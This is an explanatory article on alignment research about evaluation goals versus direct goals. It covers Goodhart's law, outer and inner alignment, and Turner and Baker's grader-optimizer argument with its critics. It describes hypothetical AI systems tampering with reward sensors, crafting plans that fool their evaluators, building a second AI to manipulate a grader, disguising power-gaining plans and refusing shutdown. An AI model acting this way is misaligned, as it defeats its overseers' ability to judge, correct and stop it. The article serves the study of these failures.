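# Can an AI be aligned to a goal specified by an evaluation?

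## What is the difference between a goal, a proxy and an evaluation?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intend. The designers usually want an outcome in the world, such as safe roads or healthy patients, but they can rarely program that outcome into a machine. They can usually supply a way to judge the system, such as a person who approves or disapproves, a program that runs tests, or a formula that turns a result into a number. Researchers disagree about whether a system that aims to be judged well will reliably produce the outcome its designers want.

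A common example in this debate is an AI whose designers want it to make diamonds. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *diamond maximizer* (2015) poses the open problem of describing a program that, given practically unlimited computing power, would create about as much diamond as physics allows. The goal is deliberately simple. Yudkowsky measures it by counting the carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms and adding up how long they stay that way. Applying this measure doesn't require a theory of human happiness, so any remaining difficulty cannot come from the vagueness of human values.

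Suppose a company puts an AI in charge of a factory. The amount of diamond the factory makes is the *intended quantity*, which is what the designers want more of. A *proxy* is a different quantity, usually easier to measure, that tracks the intended quantity in ordinary cases. One proxy for the amount of diamond is the number of clear stones hard enough to scratch sapphire, since nearly all such stones in a jeweller's stock are diamonds. An *evaluator* is a person, program or function that scores plans or outcomes. In this example, the evaluator is an inspector who looks into the vault through a camera each evening and types in how many diamonds are there.

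Proxies and evaluations are easy to confuse. The number of stones that scratch sapphire is a proxy, and it depends only on the stones. The figure the inspector reports is an evaluation. It also depends on the inspector, the camera and the keyboard, so it can change even if the stones don't. An agent has a *direct goal* if it aims at the intended quantity, and an *evaluation goal* if it aims at a high score from an evaluator.

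A *plan* is a sequence of actions, and the *actor* is the part of a system, or the whole agent, that proposes plans for an evaluator to score. A *utility function* assigns each possible outcome a number for how good it is. That number could be the count of carbon atoms, the count of hard clear stones or the figure the inspector types, so an agent with a utility function could have any of these kinds of goal. *Reward* is a number that designers send to a learning system to adjust its behaviour during training. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) separates the observed reward, which the agent receives, from the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers had in mind. Both score the same state of the world, the first with the reward function currently in the machine and the second with the one the designers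 meant.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls a reward misspecified when it ranks outputs in a different order from the true objective. A difference in the numbers alone does no harm, so an inspector can double every count and still rank vaults correctly. The reward would be misspecified if the inspector ranked a vault of fakes above a vault of diamonds.

### Four meanings of "specified by an evaluation"

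Moissanite is a crystal of silicon and carbon that looks much like diamond and, like diamond, scratches sapphire. Each carbon atom in it bonds to four silicon atoms, so a vault full of moissanite contains no diamond by Yudkowsky's count. Suppose the factory can grow ten moissanites for the price of one diamond, and the inspector cannot tell them apart on camera. Whether the AI would fill the vault with moissanite depends on how the evaluation enters its goal, and there are four possibilities.

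The agent may seek a high reading from an evaluator that physically exists, such as a large number typed by the inspector. Growing moissanite works well for this, because the figure comes out ten times larger for the same money, but cheaper options work even better. Everitt and colleagues describe a small grid world in which an agent earns reward for the diamonds its camera shows in a goal area. The agent can also add fake diamonds to the camera's picture, so it collects the most reward by covering its whole view with fakes and then walking to the goal area. This is *tampering*, which means changing the evaluator, its sensors or its output so that the score rises without the intended result. Growing moissanite instead exploits an error that the inspector and the camera already make, which Everitt and colleagues class as gaming.

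Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, makes the same point with an example in which a person presses a reward button when they see an apricot on a plate. The designers intended a real apricot to be the only effective way to get the button pressed. A more capable agent that wants the button pressed could make a fake apricot or take over the button. For trained AI, the most discussed version of this motive is that of the reward-seeker, which Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes as an AI that wants high reward on the current episode, the stretch of activity that training is scoring.

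An evaluation can also be a function E that rates plans without an inspector. For example, E(p) might be the number of diamonds that a careful gemmologist, who need not exist, would expect after reading plan p. The agent looks for the plan with the highest rating. Putting photographs on a camera lens doesn't raise the rating, because E takes no camera input. But the moissanite plan gets the highest rating if its wording would lead the gemmologist to expect more diamonds than any honest plan would. Such a plan is an *adversarial input*, one that gets a high score by exploiting an error in the evaluator. Here the error is in how the gemmologist would read the plan, and it occurs before any stones are grown.

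Alternatively, the agent may predict the outcome of each plan and score that outcome by a built-in rule U. If the rule is Yudkowsky's count and the agent understands chemistry well, it foresees that a plan would produce a vault of silicon carbide, scores the outcome at zero and rejects the plan, however much the result would impress the inspector. But if the programmers wrote "carbon atoms with four covalent bonds" and forgot to require that the neighbours also be carbon, silicon carbide and natural gas would both count. Formally, this agent resembles the one that looks for highly rated plans, because if E(p) is defined as the expected value of U under plan p, the two formulas select the same plan. Whether the two agents still differ in any real way under that definition is one of the main points in dispute.

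Finally, the designers may have used the evaluator only for training. The learning algorithm adjusted the system using the inspector's figures as reward, and the inspector retires the day the factory opens. This history doesn't determine what the agent now pursues. It might pursue diamonds, sparkle, or large figures from inspectors, and whether it favors the moissanite plan depends on which. Alex Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, compares a training signal to a chisel, which shapes a statue without having to resemble it.

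By definition, an agent has an evaluation goal only if it aims at the inspector's reading or at the rating of its plans. An agent with its own standard seems to have a direct goal if that standard is right and to pursue a proxy if it is wrong. Training by evaluation could produce any of these agents.

### Goodhart's law

An agent that pursues anything other than the intended quantity is subject to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 discussion of British monetary policy, Goodhart wrote that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

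Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, put this in terms of two functions. G(s) is the true value of a state of the world s, and M(s) is the value of the proxy there. Someone who does not know G has to act on M, for instance by accepting only states in which M(s) reaches some threshold. The link between M and G can then fail in four ways, which Scott Garrabrant had distinguished in earlier work:

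- Regressional: choosing high values of the proxy also chooses flattering errors. If estimates of the diamond in ore samples contain random errors that vary as much as the true contents do (both on a bell curve), a sample that reads 10 carats above average holds, on average, only 5 carats more than average.
- Extremal: very high values of the proxy occur in conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. Hard clear stones are nearly all diamonds in a jeweller's stock, but a factory that wants billions of them will find that moissanite is the cheapest kind.
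- Causal: someone raises the proxy by a route that does not pass through the goal. A heavier vault usually means more diamonds, and shovelling gravel into it makes it heavier.
- Adversarial: another agent, with aims of its own, exploits the choice of proxy. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the British paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

These types differ in how much damage they do. The regressional effect applies to every inexact measure, but it is mild in the simple case. The ore sample with the highest reading is still richer than average, only less rich than its reading suggests. The *optimizer's curse*, the tendency of the highest-scored option to have too high a score, is an example of this effect. The adversarial type is more worrying for an evaluation goal. Manheim and Garrabrant model an incentive as adding the regulator's metric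 to the agent's old goal, and the sum is the agent's new goal. The cobra breeders presumably kept some other interests. An AI that wants only the score is the limiting case, in which the new goal is the metric alone.

Proxies can also fail without being exploited. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns by imitating human drivers. One model predicts human steering on wide, empty roads slightly better than another, but handles rare hazards much worse. Hazards matter most, but because they are rare they have too little weight in the average imitation score, which can therefore favour the more dangerous model.

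### Outer and inner alignment

Designers need a good measure of what they intend, and they also need the system to learn that measure, which training does not guarantee. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave these two problems their usual names. *Outer alignment* is the problem of closing the gap between what the programmers intend and the base objective, the criterion by which training selects among possible systems. *Inner alignment* is the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and the objective that the trained system itself uses, if it searches among options by an objective at all.

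Hubinger and colleagues illustrate an inner failure with an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in a maze. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent might go for either, and we can't tell which from its training record.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes nearly the same distinction, between "goal misspecification" and "goal misgeneralisation", and describes an experiment for each. In one, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. In the other, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The factory could have an outer failure, if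 the inspector rewarded moissanite during training, or an inner failure, if the inspector rejected every fake but the agent still learned to pursue sparkle.

The boundary is less clear than these cases suggest, so the essay *Outer vs inner misalignment* goes through several definitions in turn. One difficulty for evaluation goals is that the base objective ranks systems or their behaviour, and it is unclear what it would mean for a system to adopt such a ranking as its own goal. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Turner quotes, said the hope was that the system adopts "that same thing, or some reflection of that thing", and admitted that this way of talking is equivocal. The factory AI could adopt the inspector's scoring by wanting large figures, by judging vaults as the inspector would, or by wanting the diamonds the inspector was trying to count. Only the last is a direct goal.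 Turner objects that inner alignment, taken literally, requires an agent that cares about the scoring.

### The two claims in dispute

The debate over evaluation goals centres on two claims. The first is that these goals always fail, because a capable enough agent that aims at an evaluation will find a way to score high without delivering the intended quantity, whichever evaluator the designers choose. The second, which Turner defends, is that they fail in a different way from close proxies. On this view, an agent that wants favourable verdicts about diamonds has a different kind of wrong goal from one that wants a slightly wrong sort of diamond.

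Either claim could be true without the other. Evaluation goals might always fail, but for ordinary Goodhart reasons, in which case an agent with its own slightly wrong standard should fail too. Or they might be a distinct kind of goal that still works when the evaluator is good enough.

In mathematics, a proof checker may be a good enough evaluator. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say alignment is a problem because the proxy that guides learning differs from what people really want. They point out that this difference can vanish in mathematics, if people state a theorem precisely and let a sound proof checker, one that accepts only valid proofs, decide whether an attempt to prove it has worked. An agent that looks for texts such a checker would accept can succeed only by finding proofs. The four meanings still differ here, because an agent whose goal is to make the checker's screen read "accepted"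 could break into the computer and skip the proof.

Few goals outside mathematics have a checker that good, and what designers should do about this depends on the second claim. If evaluation goals fail in the same way as any imperfect measure, it makes sense to keep improving the evaluator, and theorems about imperfect measures can help designers work out how accurate it has to be. If wanting verdicts is a different kind of goal, their effort would be better spent on getting the AI to want diamonds.

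## Why might an evaluation goal be different in kind from a slightly wrong goal?

*Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (Alex Turner and Garrett Baker, 2022) argues for the second claim. Turner wrote a follow-up the same year, after asking several readers about the essay and concluding that its main point had not come across. Both essays consider a design in which an actor proposes plans, an evaluator scores them, and the designers have succeeded in making high scores the actor's goal. Turner calls the evaluator a grader and the actor a *grader-optimizer*.

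An agent can grade its own plans without being a grader-optimizer. If Turner thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun, his goal is a fun day. He would be a grader-optimizer if his only goal were to find and carry out the plan that he would rate as most fun. The grader can also be imaginary, like the gemmologist, so the argument doesn't depend on tampering.

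In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. The agent's main goal is to find plans that a certain evaluator scores highly.
2. Any evaluator that people can build will misjudge some plans, and some of its mistakes will raise the score.
3. If the agent can do many things over a long time, some of its possible plans owe their scores to these mistakes and outscore every honest plan.
4. A capable enough agent can learn how the evaluator judges, and so can find those plans.
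5. The agent has no other goal strong enough to make it reject them.
6. Therefore a capable enough agent will carry out a plan that scores highly without delivering the intended quantity.

This supports the claim that evaluation goals always fail. Turner adds that they differ in kind from slightly wrong goals because an agent with a direct goal has no motive to look for such plans. An agent that wants diamonds has no use for a plan that only appears to make them. On this view, designers who try to build an evaluator that nothing can fool are working on a problem they created by giving the agent an evaluation goal.

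The fifth premise depends on how much the agent cares about the score. Turner's definition covers agents that mainly pursue the score as well as agents that pursue only the score. An AI that mostly wanted the gemmologist's approval, but also wanted diamonds a little, might turn down a plan to make moissanite.

### Two children at school

Turner and Baker imagine a mother whose son goofs off at school and who wants him to take his education seriously. They give her two ways to change him, both of which they admit are unrealistic. She can make him care about working hard and behaving well, which produces *value-child*. Or she can make him care extremely strongly about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, which produces *evaluation-child*.

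Evaluation-child chooses each day's plan using a mental model of his mother. For each plan, the model predicts the consequences and gives one mark for hard work and another for good behaviour. He carries out the plan with the highest total. Value-child predicts what each plan would lead to and discards any in which he wouldn't be working hard. At first, both boys study and both mothers relax.

Evaluation-child then learns that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and would unknowingly rate a day spent near the teacher a little too highly. So he works a little less and spends more time around the gym. As he gets much smarter, he writes out her way of judging as a rough computer program and looks for its faults. He might discover that if he draws strange runes on an unused blackboard and tilts his head 63 degrees to the left, the program returns 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9.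 By the time he is superintelligent, his behaviour has nothing to do with school, and he can compose an argument so persuasive that the program returns the largest number it can hold.

Value-child becomes just as intelligent. He wants to keep working hard, so he thinks about how his values might drift and how to prevent it. Sometimes he eats too much candy and ends up liking it more than he meant to, but on the whole his values settle. He never looks for runes, because runes wouldn't make him work harder. Turner and Baker accept that the outcome could still be bad, since a superintelligence that values hard work might transform the world to fit exactly what it means by "hard work", but they claim that the cause would be something other than a search for runes.

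A boy who draws runes on a blackboard hurts nobody, but Turner and Baker explain in a footnote how evaluation-child could become dangerous. Instead of writing the persuasive argument himself, he could program a second superintelligence, release it onto powerful computers, and tell it in advance to persuade the model of his mother. Suppose this takes fewer actions than persuading the model unaided. If he has b options at each step and a plan lasts T steps, a method that fixes k of the steps leaves b^(T−k) ways to fill in the rest. With two options per step and a saving of 100 steps, plans that build the second AI outnumber the others by 2^100, or about a million trillion trillion to one. Even if he picked at random among the plans with the top score, he would almost certainly build it. This result depends on building an AI being the shorter route, and Turner and Baker don't estimate the length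 of either.

Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to alignment discussions, asked in the comments how anyone would make value-child. Turner answered that he didn't know how to do it perfectly, but that some people really do care about working hard, so such minds are possible. He guessed that a parent might hand out M&Ms and praise at the right moments and explain what they were for. Hard-working people do show that a mind can have this goal, but not that designers can give an AI the goal they intend. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied that values instilled by some other process might also differ from the intended ones.

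Other readers doubted that value-child thinks in a distinct way, so Turner's follow-up describes the child's first day at school. While his friends talk about the video game Fortnite, he predicts that he will daydream in maths class. This clashes with his new wish to learn, and he traces the problem to the conversation, so he asks a boy called Steven whether he got problem 3 and starts walking away. Like any planner, he has predicted futures and compared them. But he left his friends so that he would pay attention in class, and the plan's high rating was a by-product.

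### Pink diamonds, white diamonds and high scores

One commenter classed the whole problem as adversarial Goodhart, in which another agent exploits the choice of proxy. Turner grants that "Goodhart" may be accurate, but thinks it hides an important difference. In his view, the number of diamonds a judge expects from a plan is not a close proxy for diamonds at all.

Turner asks us to imagine two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one who prefers pink and one who prefers white. He expects that both would make diamonds if they became superintelligent. He then compares the lover of white diamonds with an AI that wants high evaluations of diamonds. Neither has exactly the goal of making diamonds, yet he expects the person to make them and the AI not to. He isn't satisfied with the explanation that the person's goal is a closer proxy, and asks what would happen, step by step, in each case.

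The lover of white diamonds has to make diamonds to get what he wants, but an AI that wants a high rating will stop making them once it finds a better way to get one. Turner compares designing such an AI to building a superintelligent sociopath that cares only about toasters, then trying to arrange the world so that it can make toasters only by making diamonds. Such an arrangement may be possible, but he thinks relying on it would be deeply unwise. He holds this view even if the judge is more accurate. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he says that an agent that cares only about how many diamonds an extremely smart person expects from a plan doesn't care about diamonds.

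But Turner's choice of white diamonds makes the comparison easier, because white diamonds are diamonds, so more of what that person wants always means more of the intended quantity. Someone fanatical about hard clear stones also has a goal about the world and doesn't care about ratings, but if moissanite were easier to make, a superintelligent version of that person would make moissanite and no diamonds. So the thought experiment shows that some wrong goals are harmless, but it doesn't show that evaluation goals differ in kind from all other wrong goals.

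The strongest case for treating an evaluation goal as a different kind of wrong goal is probably how the agent responds when the designers correct a mistake. Someone who wants hard clear stones has one wrong idea about which stones count, and correcting it fixes the problem. But if the designers teach the gemmologist to recognise moissanite, an agent that wants a high rating from the gemmologist will look for another mistake in the ratings, because mistakes that raise its score are useful to it.

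### Two stories about Bill

Turner ends the follow-up with a quiz. In the first scenario, Bill finds his workshop windows broken and his diamonds gone. He doesn't spend time deciding how to think about the problem, because that would lower the number of diamonds he expects to end up with. He considers calling the police, then takes a few more seconds to come up with other ideas, because acting on his first idea has lost him diamonds in the past. He doesn't try to think of other explanations for the loss, because he expects that doing so would make him slightly less likely to find out in time where the diamonds went.

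In the second scenario, Bill has only ever wanted to believe that he has acquired real diamonds, and he doesn't care how he comes to believe it. As a boy, he made up plans in which he went to school and owned heaps of diamonds, and for a moment these plans fooled him into believing he had found a way to get them. When he was older, he studied psychology and neuroscience to learn how to delude himself better.

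Turner asks whether Bill is a grader-optimizer in each scenario, and the intended answers are clearly no for the first and yes for the second. The first Bill constantly uses estimates of expected diamonds, even to decide what to think about next, but he would gain nothing by inflating them. The second Bill is trying to inflate his estimate. His boyhood trick fits the definition well because it involves a plan that fools his own judgement. The neuroscience fits less well, because altering his brain so that it reports diamonds is tampering with the evaluator, and Turner says his argument doesn't rely on tampering.

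### Simple goals and internal conflict

Turner and Baker think evaluation goals fail even for simple tasks, which suggests that the complexity of human values isn't the main problem. Their examples are making diamonds, petting dogs, planting flowers, moving a single strawberry and playing tic-tac-toe. In each case, they expect a superintelligent actor that searches a large space of real-world plans to exploit the grader. Turner later made the same point about an AI that wants a person to judge that it has picked five flowers. The person knows what picking five flowers means, but a plan that has nothing to do with flowers could still produce that judgement. Turner and Baker infer that evaluation goals add a large difficulty to every task, and that most of the difficulty comes from the design.

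Tic-tac-toe is the doubtful item on this list, because a program that reads nine squares and applies the rules can score every position correctly, much as a sound proof checker can score proofs. Turner and Baker's claim is plausible only if the AI can make plans involving anything in the world, such as manipulating a human referee's feelings. Whether the claim holds therefore depends on how wide a range of plans the evaluator has to judge, which can be enormous even when the task is simple to state.

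Turner also objects to the design based on a more general rule, the *non-adversarial principle*, that people should not build a computation that searches for ways to hurt them. Even if the search fails, it wastes computing power. Someone who builds a toaster doesn't install one element to heat the bread and a tiny refrigerator to cool it down. In an actor-grader system, the actor looks for ways to trick the grader, and the designers hope that the grader can avoid being tricked.

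Dai pointed out that people often work under these conditions. Funders in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most useful ways of doing good, read proposals from applicants who may be trying to fool them. The funders try to make their evaluations harder to fool, and nobody thinks they are bound to fail. Turner replied that funders have to do this because the world already contains people who want status and power, but that someone who could design a charity from scratch would be foolish to staff it with people who care only about the funder's score. His reply is a good reason to prefer a design without the conflict, if one is available. It doesn't show that a system with the conflict must fail, since a wasteful design can still work.

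### What Turner concedes

One reader sent Turner a counterexample. Suppose a grader gives a score of 1 to sitting on a chair and chewing bubble gum in one very specific way, and 0 to everything else. An agent that takes the highest-scored plan will sit down and chew gum. Turner agreed, and said that Evan Hubinger had made a similar point months earlier. If the designers list the permitted plans in advance, the grader doesn't have to make a judgement that the agent could fool. Turner then narrowed his claim to say that nobody knows how to build an agent that searches all real-world plans and chooses one that does what people wanted but that they could not have specified themselves. Listing the plans in advance doesn't help designers much, since they usually want a capable AI to find plans that they can't.

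Turner also accepts that small action spaces are fairly safe. Some proposed agents choose the single next action that an overseer would approve of most, instead of searching over long sequences. With ten options per step, the overseer has to judge only ten actions at a time, whereas a search over twenty-step plans would have 10^20 to choose from. But if one action can be three paragraphs of English, Turner expects a smart agent to find paragraphs that exploit the overseer.

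He says that, in theory, some scoring functions give their highest score to a plan that people really want, and an agent could safely maximise one of them. But he doesn't think anyone will find one. He is about 95% confident that people will not train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident that they won't even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor. These figures are personal judgements rather than calculations. They concern only whether people can make a secure grader, so someone could accept both and still doubt that evaluation goals are different in kind.

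Turner's objection goes beyond the risk of trickery. When a commenter asked whether the design would be safe if every plan that could fool the grader disappeared, Turner said that other failures would remain because the arrangement is unnatural. He imagined himself as the grader, a simulated person with limited time to judge how happy the world will be under an AI's plan. The AI only wants him to give a high number. The scenario is uncomfortable, but it doesn't identify another failure. If no remaining plan can fool the grader, the AI can get a high number only by proposing good plans.

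### Objections about search

Turner and Baker also apply their argument to an agent that considers every possible plan and takes the one with the highest utility, an operation called *argmax*. Suppose the utility function is a simple formula for the amount of diamond that will exist 100 years from now. The agent might arrange for a great deal of diamond to exist only at that moment, or pick the plan whose consequences its model of the world gets most wrong. One commenter replied that argmax with a fixed utility function is the textbook definition of an optimal agent, and that an actor with a grader is just a utility maximiser under another name. This is a serious difficulty for the claim that an evaluation goal is different in kind from a slightly wrong goal. The diamond agent isn't trying to get a good evaluation, yet by Turner and Baker's own account it fails in much the same way, so in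 its case the exhaustive search causes the failure.

Another commenter on the first essay thought that Turner and Baker conflated an evaluator in the world with an evaluator inside the agent's planning. An AI can act on an evaluator in the world, such as the factory's inspector, and a more open-ended world gives it more ways to do so. A plan can also fool an evaluator inside the AI's planning, but the commenter saw no connection between that risk and how open-ended the world is, or how dangerous the AI's actions are. Turner replied that he had meant the inner kind throughout. He argued that open-ended settings are still harder, because more can happen in them and the number of plans grows exponentially. For example, it would be difficult to construct a position in the computer game Dota 2 that makes a human judge feel compelled to give an absurd score, but a real-life situation could play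 on that judge's particular insecurities. This is a reasonable answer about open-endedness, but it doesn't address how dangerous the AI's actions are. The main argument on that point is still the footnote about building a second AI.

The same commenter argued that powerful AI may need planning. People generate several plans and pick the best, the commenter said, and nobody has a safe substitute for this. Researchers therefore need to find a utility function that doesn't reward a planner for taking power away from humanity, and telling them to avoid high-scoring plans doesn't help them find one. Turner answered that he objects only to making the rating the goal, not to planning. He said that value-child "will kill you" if given bad values, and admitted that he had no way to get the benefits of search without the risks.

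A reader of the follow-up asked whether a person who considers more and more plans eventually becomes a grader-optimizer. Turner said no, however wide the search, because the person still isn't after a high rating. His answer suggests a test, which is to offer someone the plan that their own judgement would rate highest out of all possible plans. A grader-optimizer would want to carry it out. Someone who wants diamonds might read it out of curiosity but wouldn't act on it, because they would know that the top-rated plan out of so many is likely to be one that fools them. Another commenter made a related point by writing out argmax as a program. The program evaluates what would happen if the agent ran a given plan, but not what would happen if it used a given method to generate plans. An agent that also evaluated its methods would see that argmax tends to return a plan that fools its grader,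 and would use another method.

Commenters also disagreed about whether people plan by argmax. One thought human brains choose plans more or less by maximising a grader's output. Another thought the brain starts from plans that seem natural and adjusts them towards those that look likely to work. A third offered a formula connecting the two views. If Q(p) is the probability that plan p would ordinarily come to mind, and U(p) is its score, the planner chooses the probabilities P(p) that maximise the expected score minus a penalty for departing from Q (the Kullback–Leibler divergence between P and Q). P(p) is then proportional to Q(p) × e^U(p), so an unlikely plan needs a much higher score to be a likely choice.

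Suppose evaluation-child chooses plans this way, and an honest plan scores 8 while a fooling plan scores 10 but is a million times less likely to come to mind. He picks the fooling plan about seven times in a million, whereas with argmax he would pick it every time. But if the fooling plan scores 10 million, like the runes on the blackboard, the score outweighs its low starting probability and he picks it almost every time. Dai made a similar observation about softmax, a rule that chooses options at random but favours those with higher scores. If an AI with a flawed utility function expects far more utility from staying switched on than from obeying an order to shut down, it will refuse almost as reliably under softmax as under argmax.

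Dai's main objection was that modest search doesn't protect people from their own bad ideas. Turner had said that a sensible agent avoids searching large parts of the space of plans, and doesn't choose to think about things trying to manipulate it. Dai replied that people already do this, and still fall for scams, join cults and invent crazy ideologies. Turner answered that he usually considers at most three plans at a time, and he blamed most of Dai's cases on other people who design ideas to win followers. Dai thought that many strange religions and philosophies came from people honestly trying to answer hard questions for themselves. Turner accepted that dangerous thoughts might be more common than he had assumed, but said this didn't affect his original point, which was about agents that search for the highest score.

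Turner made similar concessions about value-child. A correspondent writing as tailcalled imagined the boy reading some popular neuroscience, asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hard-working, and dying. Turner agreed that this could happen, but said that value-child would be making a mistake he hadn't sought out. He also accepted that an agent with several values could contain some internal trickery. Its liking for luxury might push it to buy a golden laptop by stressing that the purchase would stimulate the economy and help people, which would win over its altruism. So a mind with direct goals can also have parts that work against each other, although Turner expects the conflict to disappear once the agent is smart enough to negotiate agreements between its values.

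Under these replies, evaluation-child still wants to find plans that fool his evaluator, while value-child wants to avoid them. How much safer this makes value-child depends on how often he comes across such plans anyway. Dai suggested that an AI as capable as a whole human society might have to search as much as a society does, and societies often come across dangerous ideas.

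## Do direct goals escape the same problem?

Turner's comparison of the two schoolboys begins after the mother has changed her son. Dai had asked how she would do that, and Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, asks the same question in a comment on Turner's 2022 follow-up essay, *Don’t align agents to evaluations of plans*. Whether she makes the boy want her approval or makes him want to work hard, she has to rely on her own judgement of what hard work looks like. If her judgement is slightly off, she may end up with a boy Shah calls "almost-value-child", who values challenging things that require hard work. He enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. He has a direct goal and isn't trying to fool anybody, but the goal is the wrong one.

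Shah argues that any capable AI must choose its plans very selectively, because most possible plans achieve nothing. In nearly every alignment proposal he considers promising, information from people determines what the AI selects for. If the AI ends up selecting for something slightly different, the results will be bad. An AI with an evaluation goal might trick the evaluator, while an AI with a direct goal might have different values from the ones its designers wanted. Shah thinks Turner described the first danger and ignored the second. Neither a perfect overseer nor a perfectly instilled goal is realistic, and Shah says it isn't obvious which approach would work better in practice.

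Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect. People love their mothers for years without having an exactly correct version of that love. He also imagined having a value that controls all his decisions whenever someone shows him a certain QR code and does nothing otherwise, and said his life would probably turn out much the same. He argued that an evaluator doesn't have this leeway, because one plan with a wildly inflated score is enough to ruin the result.

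Shah disagreed about evaluators, arguing that one with errors can still be good enough as long as the actor can't exploit them. If the gemmologist would misjudge a plan that no available actor could think of, the mistake does no harm.

He also thought Turner had chosen an unusually harmless kind of wrong value. If the designers mistake pictures of diamonds for real diamonds and reward an AI for making them, the AI may learn to favour plans that produce pictures. If they reward it for thinking "this will make pretty, transparent rocks" when the rocks happen to be diamonds, it may later fill the universe with clear quartz. In both cases the wrong value directs everything the AI does, unlike the value that is triggered by a QR code, and the designers end up with no more diamonds than if the AI had fooled the gemmologist.

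Turner had also suggested that realistic agents are safer because they compare two or three plans instead of all possible plans. Shah answered that some process must produce those few plans. If they closely resemble plans people have already tried, that would help for a while, but eventually people will want new ones. If the process doesn't select strongly among plans, the AI probably isn't very capable.

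### One success or two?

Charles Foster, whom Turner thanks for comments on the essay, defended Turner by distinguishing how an agent's motivation works once it is in place from how designers put it there. Turner's essay was about how the motivation works. Putting it in place is a problem for every design, since designers could also fail to make an AI pursue a particular evaluator's scores.

Foster therefore supposed that the designers succeed in giving each AI the motive they intended. The AI with a direct goal judges each choice by whether it will help make more diamonds. The AI with an evaluation goal judges each choice by how many diamonds Charles would think it leads to. The second AI will reliably make diamonds only if Charles is also an evaluator it cannot exploit, whereas the first needs only the right motive.

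Foster saw no particular reason to expect "diamond" to be a harder concept to teach than "what Charles would say". Even if it were, he felt strongly that the extra difficulty would be far smaller than that of finding an evaluator that nothing can exploit. The AI also doesn't need an infallible way of recognising diamonds. Someone might trick it into making cubic zirconia, an imitation diamond, but it would want to avoid such mistakes and would improve its own tests. An AI that wanted high estimates from Charles would instead use its ingenuity to raise the estimates.

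Shah questioned whether a direct goal avoids this kind of conflict. Suppose an AI that wants diamonds finds it could save energy by allowing some impurities. It runs fleets of factories, so even a 0.001% improvement is enormous in absolute terms, and it spends time working out whether the impure stones would still be diamonds. Shah said one could describe this as the AI searching for errors in its own concept of a diamond and then having to defend the concept against that search.

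Foster answered that the wish for diamonds also guides how the AI thinks about its concept of a diamond. The AI might notice that if it relaxes its standard today, it could end up filling the universe with things it now considers clearly not diamonds. So it might refuse to change the standard, or accept 99.9% purity only after finding a way to commit to never going lower. He guessed, with low confidence, that it would tolerate roughly as much impurity as it knew of when it formed the concept. This explains why the AI would protect its concept, but it doesn't show that the concept is right, because an AI that had learned to want hard clear stones would protect that standard just as carefully.

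Shah also thought Foster's comparison was uneven, because it included the human evaluator for the AI with an evaluation goal but only the AI itself for the one with a direct goal. If the designers are included in both cases, they also have to work to make a direct goal match what they want. Foster replied that an AI with slightly wrong values has no particular wish to make them worse, and would even try to stop them from drifting further. Shah rewrote this reply for an AI with an evaluation goal and asked which part had become false. That AI doesn't prefer mistaken high scores to deserved ones either, and it has a reason to keep its evaluator as it is.

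Shah then challenged Foster to describe a way for an evaluation goal to fail that has no counterpart for a direct goal. He gave an example that does have one, an AI called Bob that wants a high estimate of how many diamonds it has and hacks its brain so that it feels as if it has lots of them. In the direct-goal counterpart, Bob's designers rewarded it at times when it saw diamonds. It came to value the sight of them, so it hacks its brain to see them everywhere.

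### The deeper problem

Shah's main reply to the count of two successes against one was that both depend on the same deeper problem of judging a model's plans correctly. Designers who misjudge plans during training will sometimes reward thoughts that come from the wrong values, and so will fail to instil the goal they wanted. Instilling the right direct goal therefore requires judging plans correctly, and designers who can do that already have the robust evaluator that Foster's other design needs.

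The same reasoning applies to what an evaluator sees. Turner imagined an evaluator that reads only the finished plan, such as an instruction to make a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond. An AI that chose the sequence to further its own goal would probably know what the DNA was for, but the evaluator might not. Shah answered that a good evaluator would also see the reasoning behind the plan, and perhaps even the model's whole training history. Designers training a direct goal need this information too, because without it they may reward an AI for holding a picture of diamonds in front of its camera.

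Shah called his argument very loose and pointed out a possible gap in it. An 80% solution to the deeper problem might be good enough to instil a direct goal, while an evaluation goal might need one that is more than 99% good. This gap matters because designers can train a direct goal while the AI is still fairly weak, in situations they choose, and if they succeed they may be able to stop judging its plans. With an evaluation goal, the evaluator has to judge whatever the AI thinks of for as long as it runs, including after it becomes much smarter.

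Shah doubted that designers could safely stop, even with a direct goal. He compared an AI that improves itself to people who could edit their own brains, several of whom wouldn't be careful enough to avoid destroying themselves. To keep its values through such changes, an AI has to reflect on the changes and foresee what each will do. Shah argued that a good evaluator could be just as careful, for instance by rejecting any plan that makes the AI far more powerful without making the evaluator wiser. But the evaluator would have to recognise these plans, and the AI would have a motive to disguise them if that raised its score. An AI with the right direct goal would have no such motive, so Shah's reply reduces the disadvantage of using an evaluator but doesn't remove it.

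Foster accepted that there was a deeper problem, but he thought it was understanding a model's internal reasons for its decisions. Designers who understood these reasons could reward only thoughts with the right motives, even if the plans were too complicated to assess. Shah said this would count as judging the plans correctly. If people can see that an AI made a plan to achieve their goals in the normal way, they can trust the plan without predicting exactly what it will do.

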